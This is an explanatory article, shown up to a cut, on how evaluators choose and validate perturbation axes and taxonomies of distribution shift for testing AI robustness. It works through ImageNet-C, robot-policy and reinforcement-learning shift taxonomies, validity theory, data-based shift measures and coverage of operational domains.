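# Choosing perturbation axes for evaluating AI generalization: what makes a taxonomy of distribution shifts valid

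## What is a perturbation axis, and what would make a set of them valid?

A perturbation axis is a named dimension, such as weather or blur, along which an evaluator deliberately changes test conditions to see how an AI system's performance changes. Evaluators need these axes because people use a system on different data from the data it was trained on, and a high score on data that resemble the training data is weak evidence of how it will perform on other data. A robustness report usually gives a score for each of several axes, and often an average over all of them. The conclusions a reader can draw from those scores depend on which axes the evaluator picked and what the reader wants to know.

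### One classifier, in fog and in blur

An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of categories. Suppose developers train one on clear daytime photographs of vehicles, and a road authority wants to use it with a motorway camera. There will sometimes be fog, and fast lorries will look blurred. Before the authority installs the classifier, an evaluator adds artificial fog to some test photographs, blurs others, and counts the classifier's errors.

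This case illustrates most of the field's vocabulary. A distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the data in a test or in use. Here, the camera will deliver a different mix of pictures from the one the classifier learned from, including some sorts that never appeared in training. The target conditions are the conditions of use about which the evaluator wants to draw a conclusion, here those on the motorway. A perturbation is one specific, deliberate change to a test case, such as adding a fog layer of a particular density to a photograph. All the fog perturbations, from thin to thick, form a factor because they change the same feature of the picture. An axis is a named group of one or more factors, so an evaluator might group fog, snow and frost as "weather". Severity is how strongly the evaluator applies a perturbation, and the base condition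 is the unperturbed test, here the clear photographs. A taxonomy of shifts is an organised set of axes offered as a description of how conditions can differ from the base.

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced a real test of this kind, ImageNet-C. It applies 15 types of corruption, each at five severities, to the validation pictures of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, for a total of 75 variants. The corruptions are divided into four groups: noise, blur, weather and digital. The blur group contains defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom. The weather group contains snow, frost, fog and brightness, though brightness could as easily have gone in a separate lighting group. An algorithm generates a different pattern of fog for each picture.

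A perturbation can be so severe that the test stops making sense, because an image can still be labeled "lorry" when nobody could find a lorry in it. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark that uses ImageNet-C images among others, leaves out severity 5 because the damage often hides the object.

### Three kinds of shift

Write x for a picture and y for its correct category. The joint distribution p(x,y) gives how often each picture occurs together with each category, and it splits into two parts:

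$$p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$$

Here p(x) is how often each picture occurs, and p(y|x) is how likely each category is to be the correct one, given the picture. Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, a textbook on evaluation, classify shifts by what changes and what stays the same. Applied to the road camera, their three kinds look like this:

- Covariate shift: p(x) changes and p(y|x) stays. Foggy pictures become common, but any given picture keeps the correct category it always had.
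- Concept shift: p(y|x) changes. The training labels put pickups under "car" and the road authority counts them as lorries, so the same picture has a new right answer.
- Label shift: p(y) changes and p(x|y) stays. Lorries make up a tenth of the training pictures and half of the night traffic, while lorries look just as they did.

(Truong and Koyejo mostly write about test questions, with x for the question and y for a model's response to it. The algebra is the same, but on their reading an update to the model also counts as concept shift.)

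These kinds of shift overlap. Label shift is based on the other way of splitting the joint distribution, p(x,y) = p(y)p(x|y), and a change in p(y) generally changes p(y|x) too. Suppose all vehicles are vans or lorries, and a certain dim outline appears in 20% of lorry pictures and 10% of van pictures. If lorries are a tenth of the traffic, the outline belongs to a lorry about 18% of the time. If they are half of it, that rises to 67%. The best guess for that picture changes from van to lorry, even though the vehicles look the same as before. So it's probably safest to treat the three names as assumptions about which part of the joint distribution stays fixed.

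The assumptions determine what an evaluator can do about the shift. Truong and Koyejo note that under covariate shift, the evaluator only needs to reweight the existing test results by how often each kind of case occurs in use. Under concept shift, no reweighting recovers the right answer, so the evaluator has to collect data from the target conditions or model the change explicitly. When data from both the test and target conditions exist, statistical tests can help distinguish the types of shift. *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (2022) gives separate tests for changes in x, in y, in x given y and in y given x.

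Evaluators normally use fog and blur to test covariate shift, distorting the image and keeping the label. A suite made up entirely of distorted inputs therefore contains no deliberate test of concept shift (a change in p(y|x)), however many distortions it includes. That may be tolerable for photographs, but it looks much worse for tabular data (rows of records with one column per attribute). In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) examined natural shifts in five tabular datasets with 86,000 model configurations and found that changes in p(y|x) were the most prevalent. They also warn that earlier findings about which algorithms do well can fail to hold once p(y|x) changes.

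### The score drop and its average

The usual score for an axis a is the loss of accuracy relative to the base condition:

$$D_a = \text{accuracy(base)} - \text{accuracy}(a)$$

With k axes, the usual summary is the plain average, which gives every axis the same weight:

$$\bar{D} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{a} D_a$$

Subtracting a network's error on clean pictures can change the conclusion. Hendrycks and Dietterich's main measure adds up a network's errors on corrupted pictures and divides by the errors of AlexNet, an older network, so AlexNet scores 100 and lower is better. ResNet-50, a later and more accurate network, scores 76.7. But its error on clean pictures was also lower, at 23.9% compared with AlexNet's 43.5%. When Hendrycks and Dietterich subtracted each network's clean error before dividing, they found negligible change from AlexNet to the ResNet networks. The newer networks made fewer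 mistakes in fog and blur largely because they made fewer mistakes in general. The total error is therefore useful for choosing the better classifier, while the increase over clean error measures how gracefully a classifier degrades.

Equal weighting is also a choice, and an easy one to overlook. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as expected accuracy over corruptions, where the probability of each corruption approximates its frequency in the real world:

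$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\big[\,P(f(c(x)) = y)\,\big]$$

In this formula, f is the classifier, c is a corruption, and C is the set of corruptions. The benchmark summary averages the 15 corruption types with equal weights, so fog counts as much as JPEG compression, even though the two are unlikely to occur equally often on any particular camera.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Two classifiers are both 90% accurate on clear pictures. On the motorway, 2% of frames are foggy, another 20% are blurred, and the remaining 78% are clear.

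| | Accuracy, clear | Accuracy, fog | Accuracy, blur | Plain average drop | Drop on the motorway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier 1 | 90% | 60% | 80% | 20 points | 2.6 points |
| Classifier 2 | 90% | 80% | 72% | 14 points | 3.8 points |

Classifier 2 wins on the plain average and loses on the road. Nothing is wrong with any single measurement in the table.

### Valid for what?

Whether "fog and blur" is a valid set of axes depends on how the scores will be interpreted and used. The American Educational Research Association's *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the reference work for people who build exams and psychological tests, treats validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of scores for a particular use. On that view, it is a mistake to speak of the validity of a test by itself.

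Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to AI in *Measurement to Meaning*. In their example, a system's success on International Mathematical Olympiad problems is reasonable evidence that it can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, but much weaker evidence that it reasons like a human expert. They distinguish claims about a criterion, which is directly observable (such as accuracy on the textbook questions), from claims about a construct, which is not (such as mathematical reasoning). A claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what was measured.

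People put scores from perturbation axes to at least four uses:

- finding weaknesses, so that developers know what to repair;
- ranking models, so that a buyer can choose between them;
- predicting performance in use, such as how many vehicles the road camera will misclassify next winter;
- describing what a model is like, as in "this classifier is robust to bad weather".

The fog-and-blur list is good enough for finding weaknesses. Classifier 1 loses 30 points in fog, which is useful for its developers to know even if the motorway is foggy only a few days a year. The list can be short and unbalanced, as long as nobody assumes that the classifier handles conditions the list doesn't test.

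Now suppose the road authority uses the same scores to predict its error rate. It needs to know how often fog and blur occur on its roads and how severe they are, and it needs some reason to think that simulated fog affects the classifier as real fog does. Lorries will sometimes be both blurred and foggy, a combination the evaluator never tested. The classifier will also face darkness, low sun and spray on the lens, which aren't on the evaluator's list. The prediction is therefore mostly unsupported, even though the pictures and scores are the same as before.

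Ranking is less demanding than prediction because only the order of the models has to carry over, but the table shows that even the order can reverse.

Reynolds (2026) argues in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that even careful evaluators can draw unsupported conclusions from sound results. A single result can give good support for an extension to further test items made by the same rule, but little for an extension to open-ended professional work. Two well-supported steps also need not add up to a supported conclusion. For example, one sound study might show that scores on artificial fog carry over to new pictures with artificial fog, and another that a traffic-monitoring product, with a human checking its output, works on a real motorway in real fog. Together they don't show that the fog score predicts anything about the motorway, because the product study never used the fog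 score as an input. Reynolds recommends checking whether the two studies match in object, population, conditions, outcome and period. Where they differ, the combined conclusion needs further evidence.

### Kinds of evidence

Evaluators have borrowed names from psychology for the kinds of evidence that can support an interpretation of scores. Content evidence shows whether a test covers the full range of what the conclusion is about or, in the words of *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), "only an easily measurable subset". Criterion evidence shows whether scores agree with, or predict, an independent outcome that matters, such as the road camera's logged errors. Convergent evidence shows that different tests meant to measure the same thing, such as artificial fog and photographs taken in real fog, rank models alike. Discriminant evidence shows that tests meant to measure different things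 do not agree too closely. If the drop in scores under fog tracks the drop under blur as well as it tracks the drop on a second fog test, the "fog" and "blur" tests may be measuring the same thing.

Writers group these kinds of validity differently, though the difference matters little here. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, places all the kinds under construct validity, which it defines as how well a score provides evidence for claims about what the benchmark is supposed to measure. Salaudeen and colleagues keep content and criterion validity separate from construct validity.

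The fourth use, describing what a model is like, raises a deeper disagreement. Someone who calls a classifier "robust to weather" may mean only that its scores drop little on average over fog, snow and frost. Or they may mean that it has a latent trait, an unobserved attribute that evaluators infer from the pattern of scores and assume causes it. The second claim is much stronger, because it implies that something in the classifier makes its fog, snow and frost scores rise and fall together, and so that its score on a new weather test should follow them. Factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of scores that move together, can check for the pattern, but the cause is harder to establish. Truong and Koyejo point out that direct links between test items could produce the same correlations without a common cause, and that data often cannot distinguish the two explanations.

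Salaudeen and colleagues acknowledge that their claim-by-claim view of validity is not universal, and contrast it with the psychometrician Denny Borsboom's. In his definition, a test is valid for measuring an attribute if and only if the attribute exists and variation in it causes variation in the scores. The dispute hardly matters to a road authority that only wants an error rate. But anyone who wants to say that a model has "weather robustness" can't easily avoid Borsboom's requirement, because the phrase already refers to an attribute.

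### Five conditions

Whether evaluators derived their axes from theory, from past failures or from whatever was easy to program, the support that a set of axes can give depends on five things:

- Coverage. The suite has to contain a large enough share of the relevant conditions and of their combinations. Fog and blur leave out the night.
- Predictable combination. Results on single axes have to tell the evaluator what happens when several conditions change together. If fog costs 30 points and blur costs 10, the two at once might cost 40, or 32, or nearly everything.
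- Representativeness. The kinds, strengths and frequencies of the tested changes have to match those of the target conditions closely enough for the purpose.
- Faithful labels. A perturbation called "fog" has to test fog, and it has to leave the correct answer intact. Reynolds borrows a relevant puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who showed that the same observations always fit rival generalisations. A good fog score fits "copes with fog", "copes with low contrast" and "copes with the textures this algorithm draws" equally well, and a thousand more pictures from the same algorithm would not separate them.
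- Warrant for any claim about traits. An axis is a heading under which somebody has grouped tests, and it takes further evidence to show that the heading corresponds to an attribute of the model.

Each use needs some of these conditions more than others. A developer looking for weaknesses can tolerate poor coverage but needs faithful labels, because a team that tries to fix "fog" when the problem was low contrast may well fix the wrong thing. An evaluator who wants to predict accuracy on the motorway needs coverage, predictable combination and representativeness (or a direct trial on the motorway). The evaluator doesn't need any claim about traits, because a set of axes might predict the error rate very well even if its headings match nothing inside the classifier.

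## How do researchers arrive at their lists of axes?

Published lists of changed conditions for testing classifiers and robots come from roughly five sources: experience of what tends to go wrong, the inputs and outputs of the system, a model of how the data arise, a review of earlier studies, and measurements of the data themselves. The source of a list limits what researchers can claim for it. For example, a list based on experience may be realistic but have gaps that nobody has noticed, and one that follows from definitions may be complete but too coarse for an evaluator to choose tests from.

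### Collecting familiar nuisances

Most of the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C (2019) were already familiar problems to anyone who worked with cameras. Hendrycks and Dietterich explain that Gaussian noise appears in low light and that bit errors can cause impulse noise. Motion blur occurs when a camera moves quickly, and zoom blur when it moves quickly towards an object. Frost forms on lenses and windows.

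Hendrycks and Dietterich expect a method that does better on their corruptions to be more robust in general, because the corruptions are "diverse and numerous". This argument treats the 15 corruptions as a sample from a much larger population, most of which nobody has programmed. That explains why they discourage researchers from training on the test corruptions. If a network has been trained on artificial fog, its accuracy on fog is weak evidence of how it would perform on a new corruption. They also wanted a standard list, so that researchers could not pick the corruptions that suited their own methods.

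They support the training rule by citing an earlier finding that training a network on one type of blur is not enough to make it handle other types. This finding raises a doubt about the sampling argument, because if skill with one blur doesn't carry over to another, skill with 15 corruptions may not carry over to a sixteenth.

The sample also wasn't drawn by a procedure that would make it representative. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) objects that ImageNet-C has three kinds of noise and four kinds of blur, but no occlusions (where something hides part of the object), translations or rotations. Hendrycks and Dietterich did include translation, rotation and a slight tilt of the viewpoint in their companion benchmark, ImageNet-P. But ImageNet-P measures whether a network's prediction changes from one frame to the next, so these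 perturbations don't count toward the ImageNet-C average.

Since that average counts every corruption type equally, the choice of types also determines how much each kind of corruption contributes to the score. Blur makes up 4 of the 15 types, or 27% of the score. If the designers had included eight types of blur, its share would have been 8 out of 19, or 42%, even though real cameras would produce blurred pictures just as often as before.

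Lists of this sort are easy to extend, and each entry has a plausible real-world cause, though the artificial version may not affect a network as the real one does. There is no point at which the lists' makers could call them complete.

### Deriving categories from a robot's inputs and outputs

Robotics researchers had plenty of lists by 2025, but each group tended to use its own. Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, proposed a common scheme called STAR-Gen. It starts from the robot's policy, the program that takes in camera images and a written instruction and puts out movements. Compared with a base task, a perturbation is:

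- visual, if it changes the distribution of images at the start of the task;
- semantic, if it changes the instruction;
- behavioural, if an expert policy, meaning one that succeeds at the task, would have to act differently.

A perturbation can have one, two or all three of these labels. Three yes-or-no labels give 2³ = 8 combinations, and removing the one in which nothing changes leaves 7 categories. The base task "put carrot on plate" provides an example of each:

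| Change | Image | Instruction | Required action | Category | Axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The camera has a new position | changes | same | same | visual | Viewpoint |
| "Put the orange object on the plate" | same | changes | same | semantic | Object Properties |
| The carrot is heavier but looks the same | same | same | changes | behavioural | Hidden Object |
| The carrot starts in a different place | changes | same | changes | visual + behavioural | Object Poses |
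| "Put carrot in sink" | same | changes | changes | semantic + behavioural | Spatial Multi-Object |
| A purple carrot replaces the orange one, and "put orange carrot on plate" becomes "put purple carrot on plate" | changes | changes | same | visual + semantic | New Object Property |
| A zucchini replaces the carrot, in the sink area and in the instruction | changes | changes | changes | all three | New Object |

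The purple carrot is more than a visual change only if the base instruction mentions colour. If the base instruction were "put carrot on plate", it could stay the same, and the purple carrot would be a purely visual change. The category therefore depends on the wording of the base task as well as on the change to the scene.

Gao and colleagues regard the seven categories as exhaustive for the policies they consider, and three labels can indeed be combined in seven ways. (A robot with a sense of touch would need a fourth label, for 15 categories.) Read literally, though, the definitions may leave out some changes that happen during a task. "Visual" refers to the images at the start, so a lamp that fails halfway through may fit no category, since it changes neither the starting image nor the instruction and may not change the required movement. This matters little for short tasks such as moving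 a carrot, and a broader definition of "visual" would cover such cases.

A larger limitation is that the categories are broad. A dim lamp, an orange plate and a moved camera are all "visual". The 22 axes inside the categories give evaluators more practical guidance, but they do not follow from the arithmetic. Gao and colleagues drew them from challenges in the robotics literature. They describe the set as "empirically derived", call the grouping subjective, and expect others to add axes. Their judgement shows in the Internet Knowledge axis, which covers any outside knowledge that does not fit under the other semantic axes, including references to celebrities, the colour of tennis balls, and typing errors.

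They also checked whether the categories match how robots behave. Their real-robot benchmark had 4 base tasks and 55 perturbations covering 13 of the 22 axes. They calculated the correlation between models' scores on different axes, where 1 means the scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they show no such pattern. The average correlation was 0.84 between visual axes and 0.87 between semantic + behavioural axes, compared with 0.02 between axes from different categories. But the average was only 0.36 between visual + behavioural axes and −0.07 between semantic axes. Gao and colleagues suggest that the semantic axes don't correlate because they require very different kinds of reasoning, which seems plausible. These figures come from a handful of models, so I wouldn't rely on any single figure.

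### Factorising the process that generates the data

STAR-Gen begins at the point where the data reach the policy. It is also possible to go further back, to the process that produces the data. Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, do this for classifiers by treating each picture as the product of a list of attributes. One attribute is the label that the classifier has to predict, and the rest are nuisances. In dSprites, a collection of simple computer-drawn shapes, the attributes include shape and colour. With K attributes, written y¹ to y^K, and a picture x:

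$$p(y^{1:K}, x) = p(y^{1:K})\,p(x \mid y^{1:K})$$

The factor p(y^{1:K}) describes how often each combination of attributes occurs, and p(x|y^{1:K}) describes how a combination appears in pixels. Wiles and colleagues assume that only the first factor changes between datasets. For example, red hearts may become rarer, but their appearance stays the same.

They study three changes in the mix. If the task is to recognise shape, these are:

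- Spurious correlation: the training set contains mostly blue ellipses and red hearts, while the test set mixes shapes and colours evenly. A classifier that learned to go by colour now fails.
- Low-data drift: the training set contains only a handful of red shapes, and the test set contains many.
- Unseen data shift: the training set contains no red shapes at all. It must contain at least two other colours, because otherwise the classifier has had no chance to learn that colour is irrelevant.

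Wiles and colleagues call these the building blocks of more complex shifts. For a label y^l and a single nuisance attribute y^a, the argument takes one line:

$$p(y^l, y^a) = p(y^l \mid y^a)\,p(y^a)$$

Low-data drift and unseen values change p(y^a), spurious correlation changes p(y^l|y^a), and the product contains nothing else that could change.

This guarantee, which has no counterpart in ImageNet-C, holds only for the attributes on the list, which someone still has to write. The people who drew the shapes in dSprites know what the attributes are. For Camelyon17, a set of tissue images, Wiles and colleagues use the hospital as the attribute, even though a new hospital can bring different equipment and staining. If the list omits an attribute that matters, the same listed attributes can produce different pixels in two datasets, which violates the assumption behind the guarantee. Wiles and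 colleagues also make every combination of attributes equally likely in their test sets, which is convenient for comparing methods but unlikely to match any particular hospital.

Distinguishing between types of shift seems useful in practice. Wiles and colleagues trained more than 85,000 models using 19 methods and found that the best method varied with the dataset and the type of shift.

Systems that act over time need a longer factorisation. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a numerical reward for what it does. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, factorise one step of this process. The world is in state s, the agent receives an observation o and takes an action a, and then the world moves to state s′ and the agent receives a reward r:

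$$p(s,o,a,s',r) = p(s)\,p(o \mid s)\,p(a \mid s,o)\,p(s' \mid s,a)\,p(r \mid s,a,s')$$

Each factor corresponds to something that can change:

- the initial state, such as where objects are when the agent starts;
- the observation mechanism, such as the resolution of the camera;
- the policy implementation, such as the numerical precision of the hardware that runs the policy;
- the transition dynamics, meaning what the agent's actions do to the world;
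- the reward mechanism, meaning what the agent gets credit for.

Wibowo and colleagues separate what changes from when it changes, which may be between training and use, during operation, or both. They also separate what changes from the effects an observer sees, such as different movements or a lower reward. For example, if obstacles move one cell at every step under a fixed rule, the agent's view keeps changing but no shift has occurred. If the obstacles begin to move two cells at a time, the transition dynamics have shifted.

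Another of their examples shows why observations alone can mislead. An agent starts on the left with probability 0.7, and its camera shows the correct side. Later, it starts on the left with probability 0.3, and its camera produces a mirror image. The agent sees "left" 70% of the time in both cases, although the initial state and the observation mechanism have both changed. The change may become detectable only when the agent moves. The taxonomy therefore works well for experimenters who know what they changed, but someone who only notices that a robot has started to perform badly can't use it to find the cause. Wibowo and colleagues leave that problem open.

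The chain rule of probability guarantees that any change in the joint distribution involves at least one of the five components, but the components are coarse, as in STAR-Gen. In tests on the CARLA driving simulator, Wibowo and colleagues assign both weather and road layout to the initial state. One method, SVEA, scored about 8% above its training reference in the easiest weather condition and about 96% below it on new road layouts, so a single verdict on its robustness to "initial-state shift" would be close to meaningless. (Both figures are approximate because the training references come from published graphs.)

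The boundaries between components also depend on notation. Wibowo and colleagues assign noise in a robot's actions to the transition dynamics, because a in that experiment stands for the action before noise is added. If a stood for the action after noise is added, the same noise would change p(a|s,o) instead.

### Reviewing published studies

A researcher can also build a taxonomy by reading what others have tested. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, reviewed 449 papers on language processing, with 619 experiments between them. Their taxonomy, known as GenBench, has five axes:

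- Motivation: a study may have a practical purpose, compare models with people, check whether a model learned the task as intended, or examine fairness.
- Type of generalisation: the study may concern new combinations of familiar elements, grammatical structure, tasks, languages, domains, or robustness to accidental patterns in the training data.
- Type of shift: p(x) may change, or p(y|x), or both, or the researchers may have assumed a shift without checking. (Hupkes and colleagues call a change in p(y|x) "label shift", whereas Truong and Koyejo call it concept shift.)
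- Source of the shift: the data may differ naturally, or researchers may have split a natural dataset or generated some or all of the data.
- Locus of the shift: it may fall between training and testing, for instance, or between a model's initial training on general text and its later training on a particular task.

Unlike fog or viewpoint, these axes classify studies. An evaluator can make the fog thicker and measure how far a model's accuracy falls, but can't do the same with motivation. Suppose a team trains a model on English reviews and tests it on Swahili ones. Its motivation is practical if it wants to know whether to launch a product in Kenya, and fairness if it wants to know whether Swahili speakers would get a worse service. Motivation is one of the five axes, so the study is classified differently in each case, even though the model, the test sentences and the score are the same.

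Confusing the two kinds of axis can make a model seem more thoroughly tested than it is. If the literature contains experiments for every value on every GenBench axis, the field has studied many forms of generalisation, but researchers may not have tested a particular model on more than one of them. Two experiments can also share a classification but give an evaluator very different information. For example, a move from old products to new ones and a move from news to medical text could both count as natural covariate shifts across domains, with the same motivation and locus.

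The additional axes are useful for judging evidence, which is closer to what Hupkes and colleagues designed them for. The source of a shift determines how much control the experimenter had. The "assumed" label identifies experiments in which nobody checked that the test data differed from the training data, sometimes because the developer had not released the training data. Without that check, a score is hard to interpret whether or not it drops.

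The review also gives an example in which the type of shift depends on how the researcher defines the input. "It doesn't run" is a complaint about software but praise for mascara. If the input x is only the sentence, the correct answer y differs between the two products, so p(y|x) changes. If x also includes the kind of product, the two cases are different inputs, and the change in p(y|x) disappears.

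A review can only find what researchers have already chosen to study. It can reveal neglected areas within its own categories, but not a type of shift that nobody has thought of. The number of papers about a shift is also a poor guide to how often users encounter it.

### Measuring the data

A fifth approach is to take two sets of data and measure how they differ. In *OoD-Bench* (2022), Ye, Li and colleagues define two such measures. Let p be the training distribution, q the test distribution, and z a feature of the input that does not determine the correct answer, such as the time of day in a picture of a lorry. Diversity shift measures how much of the data has values of z that occur in only one of the two distributions:

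$$D_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{S} |p(z)-q(z)|\,dz$$

Here S contains the values of z for which either p(z) or q(z) is zero. Correlation shift concerns the remaining values, T, which occur in both distributions, and measures how far their relation to the label y changes:

$$D_{\text{cor}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{T} \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_{y}|p(y \mid z)-q(y \mid z)|\,dz$$

Suppose the road camera's training pictures are 80% day and 20% dusk, while its motorway pictures are 50% day, 20% dusk and 30% night. Night occurs only on the motorway, so the diversity shift is ½ × 0.3 = 0.15. Suppose also that lorries make up 20% of the dusk pictures in training and 60% on the motorway, that vans make up the rest, and that the proportions by day are the same in both sets. The correlation shift is then ½ × 0.2 × (0.4 + 0.4) = 0.08.

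Neither number includes the fall in the share of daytime pictures from 80% to 50%. Day occurs in both distributions, so it doesn't count towards diversity shift, and its relation to the label hasn't changed, so it doesn't count towards correlation shift. Low-data drift, as Wiles and colleagues define it, can therefore score zero on both measures. Snow could also produce the same diversity shift as night, so the evaluator can't tell from the numbers which feature changed. With real photographs, the evaluator first has to extract z from the pixels, and the result depends on how they do it.

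Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS*, use measurement to create shifts with known features. Their subject is trajectory prediction, in which a model forecasts where road users will go. They start with about 45,000 scenarios from one driving dataset. A characterisation function c assigns a description or a number to each scenario, and a splitting function f uses it to decide which scenarios to hold back for the test. The choice of c determines the axis, and f determines which part of that axis the model doesn't see in training. Navarro and colleagues made three such splits, each with 15% of the scenarios in the test set:

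- For background agents, c counts the road users that don't affect what the vehicle should do, and f holds back the scenarios with the most.
- For safety relevance, c scores how critical the situation is for the vehicle, and f holds back the highest scores.
- For environments, c describes the road layout as a graph, and f holds back the clusters of layouts that stand out most clearly from the rest. These turned out to be relatively simple, such as long straight roads.

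As a control, they also split the data at random. They compared performance on the test set with performance on validation scenarios that resembled the training data. One measure was the distance between the true endpoint of a journey and the nearest of six predicted endpoints. Another was how often a predicted path came within 25 centimetres of another road user's actual path. Averaged over five models, the changes were:

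| Split | Change in endpoint error | Change in collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.6% | −0.2% |
| Background agents | +21.1% | −21.9% |
| Safety relevance | +10.9% | +25.6% |
| Environments | +13.0% | −5.4% |

The control makes it unlikely that the larger changes arose by chance from how the data was split. Differences in recording format or quality can't explain them either, because every scenario comes from the same dataset. They might if the test data came from another city and another company.

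In the background-agents split, Navarro and colleagues remove the background agents from the test scenarios but not from the training scenarios. The test scenarios also come from unusually busy places, so either the removal or the location could have caused the 21% increase in error.

Navarro and colleagues also report that the test sets have little overlap, and take this as evidence that each one tests something distinct. Two random sets that each contain 15% of the scenarios would share about 8% of their combined scenarios. The environments set has a 9% overlap with each of the other two, so it looks roughly unrelated to them. The background-agents and safety sets overlap by only 1%, far less than chance would produce. This suggests that scenes with many background agents seldom have high safety scores, which would make the two axes negatively related in this dataset.

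Measuring a shift makes it explicit and repeatable, but researchers still have to choose the axis. Navarro and colleagues took their characterisation functions from topics that earlier research had considered important, and they say that axes beyond their three are possible. A split can only use variation that the dataset records. They note that trajectory datasets for driving generally don't record the weather or the time of day, so no characterisation function could produce a test of fog from them.

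### One new camera, three classifications

Suppose a technician replaces the broken camera above the carrot robot with a new one on the other side of the sink. Under STAR-Gen, this is a visual perturbation on the Viewpoint axis, because the image changes but the instruction and the required movement stay the same. The classification doesn't depend on whether the robot's training data included other camera positions.

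Wibowo and colleagues would classify a replaced camera as a change in the observation mechanism, p(o|s), because the same scene now produces a different image. Their classification would also depend on when the change happened. Replacing the camera between training and use belongs to a different regime from somebody knocking it out of place while the robot is working, even if the resulting images are identical.

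Wiles and colleagues write about classifiers, so suppose the robot uses one to recognise vegetables, with camera position as an attribute. The type of shift then depends entirely on the training set. If the training set contained several positions but not this one, the change is an unseen data shift. If it contained a few pictures from this position, the change is low-data drift. If nearly all the training pictures from this position showed carrots, there is also a spurious correlation. If every training picture came from one other position, the case falls outside their definition of unseen data shift, which requires at least two values in training.

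These differences affect which results an evaluator averages together. STAR-Gen puts a new camera position and a new sink colour in the same category, while Wibowo and colleagues assign the colour to the initial state. Some evidence supports separating them. Wibowo and colleagues compiled results for Adroit, a set of robot-hand tasks, in which the PIE-G method lost about 24% of its performance under easy colour changes and 30% under hard ones. It lost 17% under easy camera changes and 81% under hard ones. The "easy" and "hard" settings aren't equivalent across the two kinds of change, so the comparison is rough. But Gao and colleagues found something similar on a real robot, where models generally performed better on visual axes, except for Viewpoint. An average over the visual category would hide this difference, and so would a single score for unseen data shift if neither the colour nor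 the camera position had appeared in training.

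## Does the list cover the ways in which use can differ from training?

An evaluator who claims that a test suite covers 80% of the relevant conditions needs a list of all the relevant conditions, which this section calls the universe. For most AI systems, nobody has written down such a list, so claims of broad coverage are hard to check.

### A universe written down in advance

Automated driving is the clearest exception. The developers of a self-driving vehicle define its operational design domain, meaning the operating conditions for which they designed it. For a shuttle, this might be the streets of one business park, by day, in no more than light rain. Khastgir (2020), in *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)*, a specification from the British standards body BSI, set out a minimum taxonomy for writing such definitions. It has three top-level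 attributes:

- scenery, meaning everything that doesn't move, such as roads and traffic lights;
- environmental conditions, meaning the weather and the atmosphere;
- dynamic elements, meaning everything that moves, such as other traffic.

Each attribute has more specific ones below it. For example, scenery includes the drivable area, which has a type, a geometry, lanes, signs, an edge and a surface. The allowed values of one attribute can also depend on another. In one of Khastgir's examples, a vehicle may drive at up to 70 mph in dry weather but only 40 mph in rain. A test at 60 mph in the rain would fall outside the domain, even though the speed and the rain are each allowed separately.

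ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023) turned this approach into an international standard, and BSI (2025) now publishes its own document as a guide to that standard. Khastgir's specification and the ISO standard help developers define which conditions matter, but they don't cover basic test procedures and they leave the choice of tests to others.

The boundary is useful partly because the vehicle enforces it. Under Khastgir's specification, the vehicle monitors its conditions, and if it is about to leave its domain, it can prompt a driver to take over or stop safely. So the shuttle's developers don't have to show that it can drive in snow if they can show that it detects snow and stops.

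A general-purpose language model has no such domain. People use the same model for poems, tax questions and computer code, and they find new uses after its release. Lanus and Freeman (2025) observe in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition* that developers intend AI systems for an "open universe" and resist drawing boundaries, often hoping that a large enough training set will include every condition. Similarly, ISO describes the domain of a "level 5" driving system, one that could drive everywhere, as "unlimited", so testers could not calculate what fraction of it their tests covered.

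A domain is probably easier to define for a product than for the model inside it. A bank could define one for an assistant that answers questions about its mortgages in English. But customers can type anything, so the assistant would have to recognise and decline questions outside the domain, and the bank would have to test whether it does.

### Missing axes, values and combinations

Even with a universe in hand, a list of axes can fall short of it in different ways. Take the road camera from earlier, whose evaluator tests fog and blur:

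- A missing axis: the list contains nothing about darkness.
- A missing value: the evaluator tests only thin fog, and the motorway also gets dense fog.
- A missing combination: the evaluator tests fog and blur separately but never together.

Missing combinations are the easiest to find, because the evaluator can work them out from the list. To find missing values, the evaluator also needs to know the range that occurs in use. Nothing in the list shows that an axis is missing. Even a complete set of categories doesn't guarantee that every axis is included. A robot suite could include a test from each of STAR-Gen's seven categories and still never change the lighting, because lighting is only one of many visual changes.

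Combinations are easy to list, but testing them all takes many trials. Seven axes that are each on or off give 7 single changes and 7 × 6 / 2 = 21 pairs, but 2⁷ = 128 combinations, counting the base condition. Ten factors with three levels each give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. A robot that ran one trial a minute, day and night, would need 41 days to try each one once, and a single trial gives a very poor estimate of a success rate.

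### What pairwise testing guarantees

Software testers faced the same explosion and responded by counting small combinations instead of complete ones. For a chosen number of factors t, t-way coverage is the share of all combinations of t values that appear somewhere in the suite:

$$CC_t = \frac{\text{combinations of } t \text{ values that appear in the suite}}{\text{all combinations of } t \text{ values}}$$

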